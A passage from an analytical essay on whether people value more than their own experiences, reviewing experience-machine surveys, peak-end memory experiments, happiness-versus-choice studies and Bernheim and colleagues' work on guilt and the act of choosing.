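| The same choice for a stranger | about 44% |
| A choice for a stranger who has already spent half her life in a machine | 55% |

In the last version, the stranger has also had most of her enjoyable experiences while plugged in, so neither option simply continues her life so far. The person choosing has no stake in the outcome.

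Weijers removes only 12 of the 84 percentage points of refusal by balancing the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Choosing for a stranger may also loosen people's attachment to their own lives, in which case status quo bias accounts for about 24 points in total. A clearer story accounts for the rest of the shift. After these changes, 45% still chose reality over the more pleasant life. Some bias may remain because all the respondents lived outside a machine, but it would have to be strong to explain their answers about a stranger who had lived in both.

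The 55% who chose the machine do not necessarily think that only experiences matter. When s = 0, a person chooses the machine whenever g is greater than r, so someone with g = 4 and r = 3 gives the same answer as someone with r = 0. Similarly, if a woman chose the comforting pill over a friend's cure, that would not show that she cares only about her mood.

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, asked people about the machine and about two more familiar alternatives, a pill that gives pleasant experiences and a pill that improves overall functioning. In their study, 29% of people accepted the machine and 53% accepted the experience pill. A dislike of machines could explain this 24-point difference, but so could a concern for contact with reality. Someone who takes the experience pill gives up much less of that contact, because she still meets her actual friends and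 reads actual books, and only her feelings about them change.

### Losing everyone you know

In Nozick's story and in De Brigard's reversed versions, changing lives also means leaving people behind. Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that specific losses like these might explain the results. Weijers's story, the *Trip to Reality*, has the same feature. A philosopher learns at a conference that she is in an experience machine, and takes a pill to see the real world, which is a bit duller than the one she knows. Nearly all her friends and family either don't exist there or are in machines of their own, and her real father is not the man she knows as Dad. Weijers found that far more people chose the machine in this story than in Nozick's. That could be status quo bias, but many of them may have been unwilling to lose their families.

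Kawall makes a related point about actual lives, with no machine involved. Suppose a woman could be much happier, and do more for other people's happiness, but only by giving up all contact with everyone she loves. Kawall expects most people to turn this down. It would be odd to describe a mother's attachment to her children as the same mistake as overvaluing a mug she received five minutes ago. Her wish to stay with them may instead be a term in her utility function.

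Weijers later tested how much relationships matter. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine that they had already tried and found vastly more enjoyable than normal life. The machine would include improved versions of everyone they loved, but no real people. He told them to consider only what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on their families and on society, and 42% said that they should accept. Another 101 people answered a version in which all their family and friends had already accepted places in separate machines and would never be in contact with them again. In that group, 68% said that they should accept.

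Weijers thinks these results weaken the experience machine argument against hedonism. But someone who accepts in the second version may still care a great deal about real people. Suppose a woman's feelings would score 9 in the machine, 6 outside with her family and 4 outside without them. She also gives 5 points to actual contact with her family and 2 to the rest of real life.

| | Machine | Staying outside |
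|---|---|---|
| Her family is outside | 9 | 6 + 5 + 2 = 13 |
| Her family has gone | 9 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

She refuses when her family is outside and accepts when they have gone. If she counted only her feelings, she would accept both times, because accepting scores 9 against 6 in the first case and 9 against 4 in the second. The 26-point rise must therefore come from people who care about something besides how their lives feel, or who doubt part of the story. For example, some may not have believed that simulated relatives would be as enjoyable as real ones.

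The 32% who would stay outside even without their families are harder for a hedonist to explain. Circumstances may matter as well. In Weijers's first survey, people who had recently felt depressed and people interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept. He tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

### When two lives feel the same

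Another way to test whether people value reality itself is to hold pleasure constant. Roger Crisp compares two lives that feel exactly the same. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, and shows courage and love. In the other, a person in a machine only seems to do these things. Shelly Kagan has a similar example without a machine, in which a businessman believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people judge that the real novelist has a better life than the person in the machine, and that the businessman's life would be better if the love and respect were real. Hedonism implies that the lives in each pair are equally good, because they feel the same.

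Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the novelist's life, unlike the simulated one, contributes something to the world, so we may be confusing a morally better life with one that is better for the person living it. This reply is less convincing for the businessman, because he is the victim of the deception, and being deceived need not reduce what he does for others.

The comparison also makes it too easy to choose reality. Rowland found that more than 90% of people thought a stranger should choose a real life over an equally pleasant one in a machine, but they did not have the option of answering that the two lives were equally good. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, call this the "Freebie Problem". Suppose a woman is 99% sure that hedonism is true. She should still prefer the real life, because it is just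 as pleasant and has a 1% chance of being better for her. Her choice shows that reality might matter to her, but not that she would give up any pleasure for it.

The economists Gonzalo Arrieta and Lukas Bolte planned an experiment to measure, in money, how much people care about things they will never experience. In their registered plan, *Red or Blue Pill?* (2023), participants make decisions for another participant, Alex, who wants two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Al Roth with handwritten notes to him from the authors. Alex will get either those books or identical ones with fake notes, and nobody will be able to tell the difference afterwards. Participants can give up part of a surprise bonus that Alex would otherwise receive to make sure he gets the original notes. They decide once assuming that Alex will learn which notes he has, and once assuming that he never will.

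Arrieta and Bolte have someone else choose for Alex, so they can leave him uninformed. If Alex chose the original notes himself, he would know that he was getting them, so his choice could not show whether they mattered to him apart from his beliefs. Philosophers usually avoid this problem by having the person forget.

The amounts show what a participant thinks matters. Someone who thinks that only Alex's beliefs matter might give up $5 of their bonus if Alex will learn the truth and nothing if he won't. Someone who thinks that only the notes matter would give up $5 either way. Someone who counts both might give up $5 if Alex will learn the truth and $2 if he won't.

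In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, 42% of participants treated a person's welfare as independent of that person's beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on those beliefs, and 29% cared about both the beliefs and the facts. So 71% gave some weight to a fact the person would never learn. The average participant also valued accurate beliefs.

These choices had money at stake and did not involve tanks, electrodes or abandoned families, so they are better evidence than most answers about the machine, though the money was Alex's and not the participants' own. Arrieta and Bolte assume that people choose for others as they would for themselves. But some participants may have wanted to respect Alex's wishes whether or not he would benefit, or may have disliked passing off a forgery. Their choices would then show that they themselves cared about something hidden from Alex, but would be weaker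 evidence about his welfare.

### Evidence about preferences and evidence about welfare

Researchers testing hedonism about welfare have good reason to set aside some answers about Nozick's experience machine. One person in Weijers's study refused the machine because of "responsibilities to others". Philosophers in Löhr's study wrote that they could not ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad. These answers overlook Nozick's condition that nobody would need the person to stay outside, and they don't address what would be best for the person choosing.

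The same answers are some of the most useful in the data for working out these people's utility functions. The philosopher would never miss his girlfriend inside the machine, and she would seem happy to him. If he refuses to enter because she would actually be sad, her feelings are a term in his utility function, even if he misunderstood Nozick's question.

The hedonist's remaining option is to say that pleasure explains these answers too. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. But even if our other desires come from the desire for pleasure, pleasure may not be their aim, and people who act on the desire to stay in touch with reality choose the less pleasant life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more modest suggestion, that people may refuse to plug in because the thought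 upsets them and they want to avoid the distress, much as some avoid a dentist who would do them good. That probably explains some refusals of the machine, but not why participants would spend part of Alex's bonus on notes that he could never identify.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse Nozick's tank. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. But those users usually deal with other real people, so someone who valued actual friendship above everything else could spend all day in Second Life and still refuse the tank. Likewise, Yudkowsky could enjoy a virtual laboratory where he made real discoveries and still refuse the pill that replaces discovery.

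Together, the experiments make it very likely that many people's utility functions include terms for things they will never experience. The size of those terms is much less certain. In Weijers's studies alone, the share of people who choose the machine has ranged from 16% to 68%, depending on the story and on whether the question is what people would do or what would be best. No single percentage therefore measures how many people care only about their own experiences. Arrieta and Bolte's 22% comes closest, but it counts people who treated only beliefs as relevant to someone else's welfare, and such a person could still refuse a comforting lie about her own son.

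A hedonist about welfare can accept all of these preferences. She can say that people who refuse the machine give up some of their own welfare for things they care about more, as the soldier does for his comrades. Someone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one wants must instead say that refusing is better for the people who want to stay outside, and that the machine is better for the minority who want to plug in.

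## Whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest

People who refuse the experience machine know that life outside it will be less pleasant. In ordinary life, it is often unclear whether people expected their choice to make them less happy. Suppose a man takes a better-paid job with longer hours, and a year later he is less happy than he would have been in his old job. He may have wrongly expected the money to make him happier, or he may have expected to be less happy and taken the job anyway to pay for his sister's degree.

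Economists who use happiness surveys make different assumptions about why people don't always choose what would make them happiest. According to *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010), many papers contain, at least implicitly, the view that people's reports of how happy or satisfied they are (their subjective well-being) show what they would choose if they correctly foresaw how happy each option would make them. Kimball and Willis think that even well-informed people would give up some happiness for other things. If so, a government that steers people towards the happier option may be giving them something they didn't want.

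### Choosing by memory

A man with amnesia who keeps using a toaster that shocks him is making a mistake, since the shock serves none of his other aims. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people with normal memories make similar mistakes, because they choose based on what they remember and they remember poorly how long a feeling lasted.

Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman showed people 16 short films without plots. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes, and each person saw only one version. People moved a knob to show how they felt as they watched, then rated the pleasure or discomfort of the whole film. The average of their strongest feeling and their feeling at the end predicted these ratings well, with correlations of 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69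 for unpleasant ones. This pattern is called peak-end evaluation. After the researchers controlled for this average, the correlations between rating and length were only 0.06 and −0.02. Longer unpleasant films got worse ratings, but only because discomfort tended to build up during them.

Another experiment tested whether people choose by such memories. Participants held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for a minute. In a separate trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. They then had to choose one of the trials to repeat, and 69% of the 32 participants chose the longer one. Of the 21 whose pain had clearly fallen during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial. On average, these 21 rated their pain at 8.5 out of 14 after a minute and 4.4 at the end of the longer trial.

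For a rough comparison, suppose their pain was steady for the first minute and then fell evenly.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total pain (rating × seconds) | 510 | about 700 |
| Average of worst moment and end | 8.5 | 6.45 |

The long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more, but it leaves a better memory. When the researchers described a long and a short trial side by side, people almost always chose the short one. They went wrong when they had to compare two memories, which suggests that most of them would accept that they had made a mistake, rather than say that they had willingly endured 30 more seconds of discomfort for a better memory.

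In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tried the same idea on 682 hospital patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes at the end of the colonoscopy. This was uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the earlier part of the procedure. The patients did not know which group they were in.

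| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 26.8 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Later rating of total discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Had another colonoscopy during follow-up (about five years) | 48% | 53% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in ratings, but it could easily explain the difference in return rates, which became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the patients' medical histories, their reasons for having the procedure and what the doctors found.

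The patients' memories were also better than one might expect from the peak-end rule. Their later ratings correlated more closely with their average pain during the procedure (0.56) than with their worst moment (0.44) or the last three minutes (0.33). Their main failing was that they almost ignored the procedure's length (0.10). The two groups' procedures differed by less than a minute on average, so the cold-water experiment is much better evidence that people will choose more pain over less.

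A preference about how something ends need not come from a faulty memory. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe a study in which people compared patients who all died after 30 days in intensive care. Three-quarters were willing to shorten a patient's healthy life in at least one case to improve that final month. The median trade was 7 to 8 months of healthy life for a single improvement, such as less pain or more support for the family. Loewenstein and Ubel take this as evidence that people don't judge a life by adding up its moments, because they gave up more than a month of healthy life for an improvement that lasted only a month.

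That doesn't quite follow, because giving up seven healthy months is an even trade if a healthy month is worth +1 and better care raises the final month from −8 to −1. But people gave up about as much time for a say in treatment decisions as for relief from pain, and it is hard to believe the two make an equal difference to how the month feels. A bias in memory can't be the whole explanation, because the patient won't be alive to remember the ending.

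### Getting used to illness

People also mispredict how they would feel in circumstances they have never experienced. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study in which dialysis patients and healthy people recorded their moods for a week when prompted at random times by a small computer they carried. The patients' moods were only slightly worse than the healthy people's, although healthy people expect dialysis to make them much more miserable.

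People probably do adapt to illness, and healthy people fail to foresee it. The patients might have exaggerated their happiness, but a study of people with Parkinson's disease found no sign of this. Researchers telephoned them and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Half believed the call came from the clinic that treated them, and half believed it came from university researchers surveying people in the area. Both groups reported the same satisfaction on average. Patients might also use the rating scale differently, perhaps by calling a day good if it is good for someone on dialysis. But patients with diabetes or emphysema used the scale much as healthy people did when rating 26 other misfortunes, including dandruff and an unpleasant boss.

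Healthy people say they would sacrifice a lot to avoid these conditions, which would be a mistake if mood were all that mattered. But patients who have already adapted say the same. Researchers asked people with a colostomy, who pass waste through an opening in the abdomen, to imagine they had 120 months to live. The median patient would give up 18 of those months to have normal bowels for the rest, although these patients' moods were similar to those of people without a colostomy. Someone who cared only about the total of her good moods would need to feel about 18% better in the remaining 102 months to make up for the lost time.

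These patients may also overestimate how much happier recovery would make them. A better test is to correct people's forecasts and see whether their choices change. Ubel and his colleagues asked people to recall good and bad events in their lives and consider whether their feelings had faded more than they expected. After this exercise, people gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But in a further study, the exercise had no significant effect on how much of their lives people would give up, or what risk of death they would take, to avoid paraplegia, amputation, a colostomy or chronic pain.

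If people wanted to avoid paraplegia only because they expected to be miserable, a more cheerful forecast should have made them less willing to risk death to avoid it. The simplest explanation for why it apparently didn't is that they also want to be able to walk, whatever their mood. The study isn't conclusive, because it could have missed a modest effect, and people may not have applied what they had just learned about their feelings to an unfamiliar question about trading years of life.

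That last possibility is real, because people can be bad at applying even their own stated preferences. Ubel's group offered people a choice between two imaginary operations for colon cancer. The first cures 80% of patients, and 20% die. The second also cures 80%, but only 16% die, and 4% survive with one of four complications. More than 90% of people said they would prefer each complication to death, yet most chose the operation with more deaths. We can call this a mistake without assuming that people ought to maximise their happiness, because they said they would rather live with a complication than die.

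### Why predictions matter

The colostomy patients illustrate a general difficulty. When someone's choice leaves her less happy than the alternative would have, we can't tell from her choice and her later feelings whether her forecast was wrong or she wanted something other than happiness.

Suppose Ruth and Omar each leave a job where they would have stayed at 6 on a 0-to-10 happiness scale. Both end up at 5.

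| | Expected in the old job | Expected in the new job | Felt in the new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Omar | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Ruth made a bad forecast and might have stayed if she had known better. Omar got what he expected, so he must have had another reason to go, unless he made a different kind of mistake. We can tell these cases apart only if we know what Ruth and Omar expected when they chose. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) therefore call it crucial to compare choices with people's beliefs about their future happiness in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*.

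Predictions also help with the case of the woman who nurses her father. A sceptic could say that she is miserable at his bedside, but that guilt would have made her even more miserable if she had stayed away. Loewenstein and Ubel doubt this about carers in general, but they knew of no evidence against it. If we ask her which choice she expects to leave her happier, she can include the guilt in her answer. If she says that she would be happier staying away and still goes, her reason for going isn't to escape the guilt.

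### Sleep or money

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people about hypothetical choices and how happy they expected the options to make them. The sample consisted of 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative US telephone survey, and 633 Cornell students. In one scenario, participants imagined choosing between two otherwise nearly identical jobs. One paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 but had unusual hours that allowed only about 6. Most participants said which job they thought they would choose and which they thought would give them a happier or more satisfying life. Twelve other scenarios involved trade-offs such as money against friends, or a social life against a good education.

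People chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. The table shows some of the exceptions, as percentages of the people who expected one option to make them happier.

| Choice | Sample | Happier with the first, chose the second | Happier with the second, chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or higher pay | National | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or higher pay | Denver | 12% | 1% |
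| More sleep or higher pay | Students | 23% | 1% |
| Following one's passion or a practical career | Students | 35% | 3% |
| A sociable college or a selective one | Students | 22% | 3% |
| A concert or a birthday | Students | 15% | 7% |
| A concert or a duty | Denver | 7% | 12% |
| An apple or an orange | Students | 3% | 2% |

If carelessness alone explained the exceptions, we would expect about as many in one direction as in the other. This happened with the choice of fruit, which the researchers included as a check because they expected only happiness to matter there. But in the choice between a passion and a practical career, more than ten times as many students gave up happiness for the career as for the passion.

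The students also rated how each option would affect 11 other aspects of their lives. Predicted happiness was by far the best single guide to what they chose, accounting on its own for 38% of the variation in their choices, compared with 21% for the other 11 aspects together. Among people who expected equal happiness, those who expected an option to bring a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher status were more likely to choose it. A one-point rise in predicted happiness went with a rise of 0.46 on the six-point scale of choice, compared with 0.12 for purpose, 0.08 for control, 0.08 for family happiness and 0.06 for status.

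Across all the scenarios, adding the other aspects to predicted happiness raised the share of variation in choices explained only from 38% to 41%. In the choice between a passion and a career, the share rose from 24% to 37%. The scenarios based on students' own lists of important decisions were among those where predicted happiness explained the least. So people may come close to maximising happiness when they choose lunch but fall far short when they choose a career.

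Someone can care about things other than happiness and still choose the happier option, as with the two pills, because she would give up too much happiness by choosing the alternative. So an agreement rate of 83% doesn't mean 83% of people care only about happiness.

Benjamin and colleagues tested this by asking some Denver patients to choose between leaving a legacy and earning more, at three different levels of income. Among those whose answers moved consistently towards the money as the income rose, 22% chose the option they expected to make them less happy in at least one of their choices, compared with an average of 12% at any single level. More people would presumably have done so if the researchers had offered more income levels.

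### Whether the exceptions are mistakes

The study compared people's choices with their own forecasts of how they would feel, so mistaken forecasts can't explain the exceptions, though other kinds of error could.

Some people may have invented a difference because they had to answer two similar questions. To check, the researchers asked some participants only about their choice and others only about their happiness. The average gap between the share who chose an option and the share who expected it to make them happier fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, so being asked both questions seems to explain only part of the gap. Careless answers could also have made aspects other than happiness look more important than they were, so 230 students took the survey twice. After the researchers corrected for inconsistent answers, purpose, control, family happiness and status still helped to explain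 choice.

Weak will may also explain why some people don't choose what they expect to make them happiest. The Denver patients who expected to be happier doing their duty but chose the concert don't seem to have sacrificed happiness for a higher aim. Many participants also said which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and 28% of these answers differed from what they thought they would choose. But when the researchers left out the cases where the two differed, or used the choices people wanted to make instead, aspects of life other than happiness still mattered.

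Only 7% of the students said that any exceptions in their answers were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. Many explained their choices by citing the happiness of family and friends, or by saying that they were giving up short-lived happiness for long-term success. These explanations are consistent with the students wanting something other than their own happiness. But people can fail to recognise their own mistakes, so the true share of mistakes could be higher than 7%.

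The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues suggest that people who try to choose rationally pay too little attention to how they will feel and too much to things they can count, such as money. People would find this mistake hard to notice. The proposal fits one of the clearest patterns in the 2012 study. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness.

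Hsee's explanation is most plausible for someone who wants the extra $60,000 but can't say what it is for. If she has considered everything she would buy with the money and still expects to be less happy, it is fair to ask why she wants it. She may have a good answer, such as her children's education or more control over her life. The explanation is less convincing for a student who chooses a career for its sense of purpose, because purpose is no easier to count than happiness.

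Someone might also choose an option to avoid other people's disapproval, in which case her choice might not show what she really prefers. The 2010 working paper argues that social or moral pressure would more likely push people towards the option with less money. This is reasonable for choices between sleep and pay, but a student's parents may well press her to choose the practical career.

### When the choice is real

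Nobody in these surveys had to take the job they chose. People may be wrong about what they would do, and giving up an hour and a half of sleep is easier in a hypothetical choice than in a real one.

*What Do Happiness Data Mean?* summarises a 2014 study in which Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones asked graduating medical students about a real decision. The students reported how they had just ranked the hospital training programmes they might join, and predicted how happy they would be in each. They usually preferred the programme where they expected to be happiest. But prestige, future career prospects, stress, social life and location also helped to explain their rankings, even after the researchers took predicted happiness into account.

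A student who chooses a gruelling but prestigious hospital might be giving up happiness now for more happiness later. To check, the researchers asked the students how happy they expected to be in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and after retirement. Including these later periods only slightly reduced the mismatch between the students' choices and their expected happiness. This suggests more strongly than the answers about imaginary jobs that some people knowingly choose less happiness, though medical students may be unusually ambitious.

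Where people live is another real choice. If people were free to move and their happiness ratings captured everything they wanted, those on the point of moving should be about equally happy in either place. With some further strong assumptions, average happiness should then be the same in every city, but it isn't. Glaeser, Gottlieb and Ziv (*Unhappy Cities*, 2016) found that people still move to some of the unhappier American cities, and that newcomers there seem to be as unhappy as longer-term residents. They suggest people accept less happiness in exchange for higher incomes or cheaper housing.

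This is a natural explanation, but it relies on how people feel after they have moved. A newcomer may have expected to be as happy as anyone else and been disappointed, like Ruth in her new job. Glaeser and his co-authors also found signs that residents of cities now in decline were already unhappy when those cities were prosperous, so the decline probably did not cause their unhappiness. To find out whether the newcomers made a mistake, someone would have to ask people before they move how happy they expect to be afterward.

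### What people are rating

All these comparisons depend on what people mean when they report their happiness. *What Do Happiness Data Mean?* asked 1,497 Americans several standard and new questions about their well-being. After each question, people divided 100 points among the time periods they had taken it to be about, and another 100 according to how much they had taken it to be about themselves, their families and wider groups.

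When people answered general questions about happiness, life satisfaction and well-being, they gave 47% to 58% of the weight to the past week and only 11% to 14% to the future. When asked how happy they had felt "yesterday", they gave 88% to the past week. They also considered other people, giving themselves 77% of the weight for general happiness and 72% for life satisfaction, and most of the rest to their families. These figures depend on people's ability to say how they arrived at an answer, but their answers did change sensibly with the wording. For example, the family's share rose from 10% to 54% when a question asked about the well-being of "you and your family" instead of "personal well-being".

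Someone may therefore give a low rating even though she is pursuing her own happiness over a longer period than the question brings to mind. A student might rate her happiness at 4 because of a bad week during exams, even if she is working towards a career she expects to enjoy for decades. Her rating would be poor evidence that she had sacrificed happiness for something else.

When people rate their happiness partly by how others are doing, happiness can look closer to utility than it is. Suppose a father rates his happiness partly by how his daughter is doing, and then turns down a promotion so that she can stay at her school. His choice may match his predicted happiness because he counted her situation in both, so the match doesn't show that he turned down the promotion for the sake of his own feelings.

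The same caution applies to life satisfaction, which matched people's choices better than happiness did. Among the Denver patients, 11% of choices went against predicted life satisfaction, compared with 17% for each of two measures of happiness. When people judge how satisfied they would be with their lives, they can consider their achievements, income and children's prospects as well as their mood. Life satisfaction may therefore match choices better only because people can include more of what they want when they judge it.

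## Measuring how much weight a person gives to their own feelings

Benjamin and colleagues found that people usually choose the option they expect to make them happier, but we can't infer from this how much happiness they would give up for something else. In the function U = 3f + m, one point of a friend's health, f, is worth three points of a woman's own mood, m. An economist would normally estimate such a weight for a real person from what she gives up. If she turns down a holiday that would have raised her mood by 6 points so that she can raise her friend's health by 2 points, she seems to give her friend's health at least three times as much weight as her own mood.

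But suppose she would have felt guilty on the beach, and the guilt would have taken away 5 of those 6 points. She then gave up only one point of mood, and the weight could be as low as 0.5. Her apparent concern for her friend may largely be a wish not to feel guilty, and she would feel guilty only because the decision was hers.

### Norma's choice

An example from a 2008 paper by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin shows how serious this problem can be. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024, revised 2025) calls the person in the example Norma. She has to divide some money between herself and a friend, and she always splits it equally because she hates being responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. But she is selfish, and fervently wishes that someone else would make the decision and give her everything.

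Suppose there is $10 to divide. Norma's utility is the number of dollars she gets, minus 8 for guilt if she could have shared and didn't. Vera feels just as bad about having all the money however she came to have it.

| Situation | Norma's utility | Vera's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Can choose, and splits equally | 5 | 5 |
| Can choose, and keeps everything | 2 | 2 |
| Someone else splits it equally | 5 | 5 |
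| Someone else gives her everything | 10 | 2 |

Both women split the money whenever they have the choice. But if a third person decides, Norma would be better off with all of it, and Vera with half. Watching the women divide money would not reveal this difference.

The proof is short. Let X be the set of options a person has and x the one she picks, and let her utility U(X, x) depend on both. From any given set, she picks the x with the highest utility. Now add any function of the set, W(X), to get

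Ũ(X, x) = U(X, x) + W(X).

W(X) adds the same amount to every option in a set, so the best option stays the best and the two functions predict the same choices. But they can give opposite answers about which set she is better off facing, because we can choose any W. For example, Vera's function is Norma's with 8 subtracted for the set whose only option is getting everything. Any economist or machine trying to learn a person's values from her behaviour alone faces this difficulty.

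We could let Norma choose between sets of options by asking whether she would rather divide the money herself or hand the decision to someone who will certainly give her all of it. She would divide it herself, because if she handed the decision over she would still be responsible for her friend getting nothing. The woman who nurses her father may be a little like this. If her brother asked whether he should hire a nurse instead, she might say no, yet be relieved to hear that he had already hired one.

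Many economists have used people's choices to measure how they feel about making a decision. If someone is indifferent between taking $2 and facing a decision that would reliably earn her $3, they infer that making the decision costs her $1. This assumes that avoiding the decision doesn't itself arouse any feelings. Bernheim and colleagues prove that choices can't be used to test that assumption. They consider someone who chooses in stages, for example a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish, and who may have feelings about each stage. However many stages we observe, we can assign any value to the dish itself and still fit all her choices by adjusting the feelings we attribute to her. The same problem arises with autonomy, because every choice exercises it, so a person's choices can't show how she would feel about having no choice at all.

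### One number for many feelings

We could instead ask Norma how happy she would be in each situation. She could then report that she would be happiest if someone else gave her everything. This supplies the missing comparison, but someone has to decide how to combine guilt, pride, relief and pleasure into a single happiness rating.

Bernheim and colleagues illustrate this with a man called Norman, whose only relevant feelings are hunger, which he scores at 3, and fatigue, which he scores at 6. Higher scores are better. When asked how happy he is, he says 4, which means he has given hunger twice the weight of fatigue. When asked how satisfied he is, he says 5, which means he has reversed those weights. Suppose he then eats a meal that makes him sleepy, and his scores change to 5 for hunger and 4 for fatigue. His happiness rises from 4 to about 4.7 but his satisfaction falls from 5 to about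 4.3, so whether the meal did him good depends on which word the researcher used.

A hedonist such as Kahneman would say that Norman can notice directly how good or bad he feels overall, without combining anything. Bernheim and colleagues find this less plausible, given how rich experience is and how much people's answers change with the wording of the question. Even if the hedonist is right, the rating measures only how good Norman feels, not how much of anything else he would give up to feel better.

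### Weighing guilt by what people choose

Bernheim and colleagues propose taking the feelings from people's reports and the weights from their choices. First, people make choices and rate the feelings they expect from each option. The researchers then estimate how strongly each feeling affects what people choose. Finally, people rate the same feelings in situations that someone else has chosen for them, and the researchers apply the weights to those ratings. If guilt weighs heavily in people's choices, and Norma reports no guilt when someone else gives her the money, that outcome will score well for her even though she never chooses it.

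In symbols, each option has a list of ratings, x₁ for guilt, x₂ for pride and so on, and a score

v = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … ,

where the βs are the weights. If two options score v and v′, the chance that someone picks the first is eᵛ / (eᵛ + eᵛ′). This allows for some randomness, so that people usually but not always pick the option with the higher score. The researchers look for the weights that best fit everyone's choices. A woman like Norma, who makes the same choice every time, would reveal little about her own weights, so the method borrows them from other people.

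The experiment ran online in August and September 2021. Of the 2,800 people who completed it, 2,365 rated their feelings in the standard way, and the main estimates come from this group. They rated their happiness and overall satisfaction from 1 to 5, along with five narrower feelings: guilt, pride, satisfaction with the money, and how fair and how unfair the result felt. They did this in three kinds of task, any of which could determine what they and a partner were paid.

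In seven "dictator games", the participant chose how to divide money with a partner who had no say. In the first game, the options were $2 for the participant and 50 cents for the partner, or $4 for the participant and nothing for the partner, and 32% chose the more equal division. In the last game, the options were $2 each, or $2.50 for the participant and nothing for the partner, and 83% chose the equal division. In the "computer choices", a computer imposed one of the same divisions, and the partner learned that the participant wasn't responsible. In the "opt-out games", which about half the participants played, they could take a payment of $3 to $5 instead of playing a dictator game, and the partner would never hear about the game.

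The table shows how many percentage points the chance of choosing an option rises when one rating goes from the bottom of the scale to the top and the other ratings stay the same.

| Feeling | All seven ratings included | Happiness and satisfaction left out |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | −13 | −19 |
| Pride | +1 | +10 |
| Financial satisfaction | +28 | +65 |
| Sense of fairness | +2 | +3 |
| Sense of unfairness | −10 | −12 |
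| Happiness | +31 | |
| Overall satisfaction | +39 | |

Happiness and satisfaction matter most, but guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction still affect choices among people who report the same happiness and satisfaction. Pride has almost no effect among these people, so the happiness and satisfaction ratings apparently already include it. Guilt keeps most of its effect, so people seem to leave some of their guilt out when they rate their happiness but take it into account when they choose. Noise in the ratings could also create this pattern, but the estimates hardly changed when the researchers corrected for it using each person's ratings from the previous game.

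### What it costs to be the one who decides

To make the scores easier to interpret, Bernheim and colleagues convert them to dollars. An outcome is worth $3, for example, if it is as good for the participant as having the computer give her $3 and her partner nothing, with no alternative mentioned.

The $4 was worth much less when participants took it themselves. It was worth $2.68 on average in the first dictator game, where the partner could have had 50 cents, and $2.31 in the fourth, where the partner could have had $2. An equal split of $2 each in the fourth game was worth $4.34, more than $4 from the computer. So the average participant differed from Norma, who would rather have everything as long as someone else decides.

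But people liked equality less when they weren't responsible for the result. Unequal divisions were worth $1.03 more on average when the computer chose them, and the more equal ones only 37 cents more. Someone who judged by the dictator games would therefore overestimate by about 80 cents how much participants gain from having the more equal division imposed on them. He would also overestimate how many gain, by 7% to more than 15% depending on the game. For example, if 60% actually gained, he might estimate between 64% and 69%.

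Part of this effect comes from participants not knowing what else was possible, since the computer usually didn't show an alternative. When it did, participants valued the more equal divisions about as much as when they made the choice themselves (the difference was 17 cents, which could easily be chance). They still valued the unequal divisions 76 cents more when the computer chose, as we would expect if choosing those divisions themselves made them feel guilty.

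The opt-out games let the researchers check the usual method of measuring what a decision is worth to people. The first column shows the value of playing each dictator game, assuming that opting out feels the same as being given the money. The second calculates it from the reported feelings of people who had to play.

| Dictator game (participant's money first) | Value inferred from opting out | Value from reported feelings |
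|---|---|---|
| $2 and $1.50, or $4 and $0 | $3.82 | $3.88 |
| $2 and $2, or $4 and $0 | $4.11 | $5.01 |
| $2 and $2, or $3.50 and $0 | $3.87 | $4.77 |

In two of the three games, the usual method undervalued the opportunity to share by about 90 cents. People felt bad about opting out, so the money they got for doing so was worth less to them than the same sum from the computer. But being able to opt out also made them enjoy sharing less. These effects shifted the estimate in opposite directions and cancelled out only in the first game.

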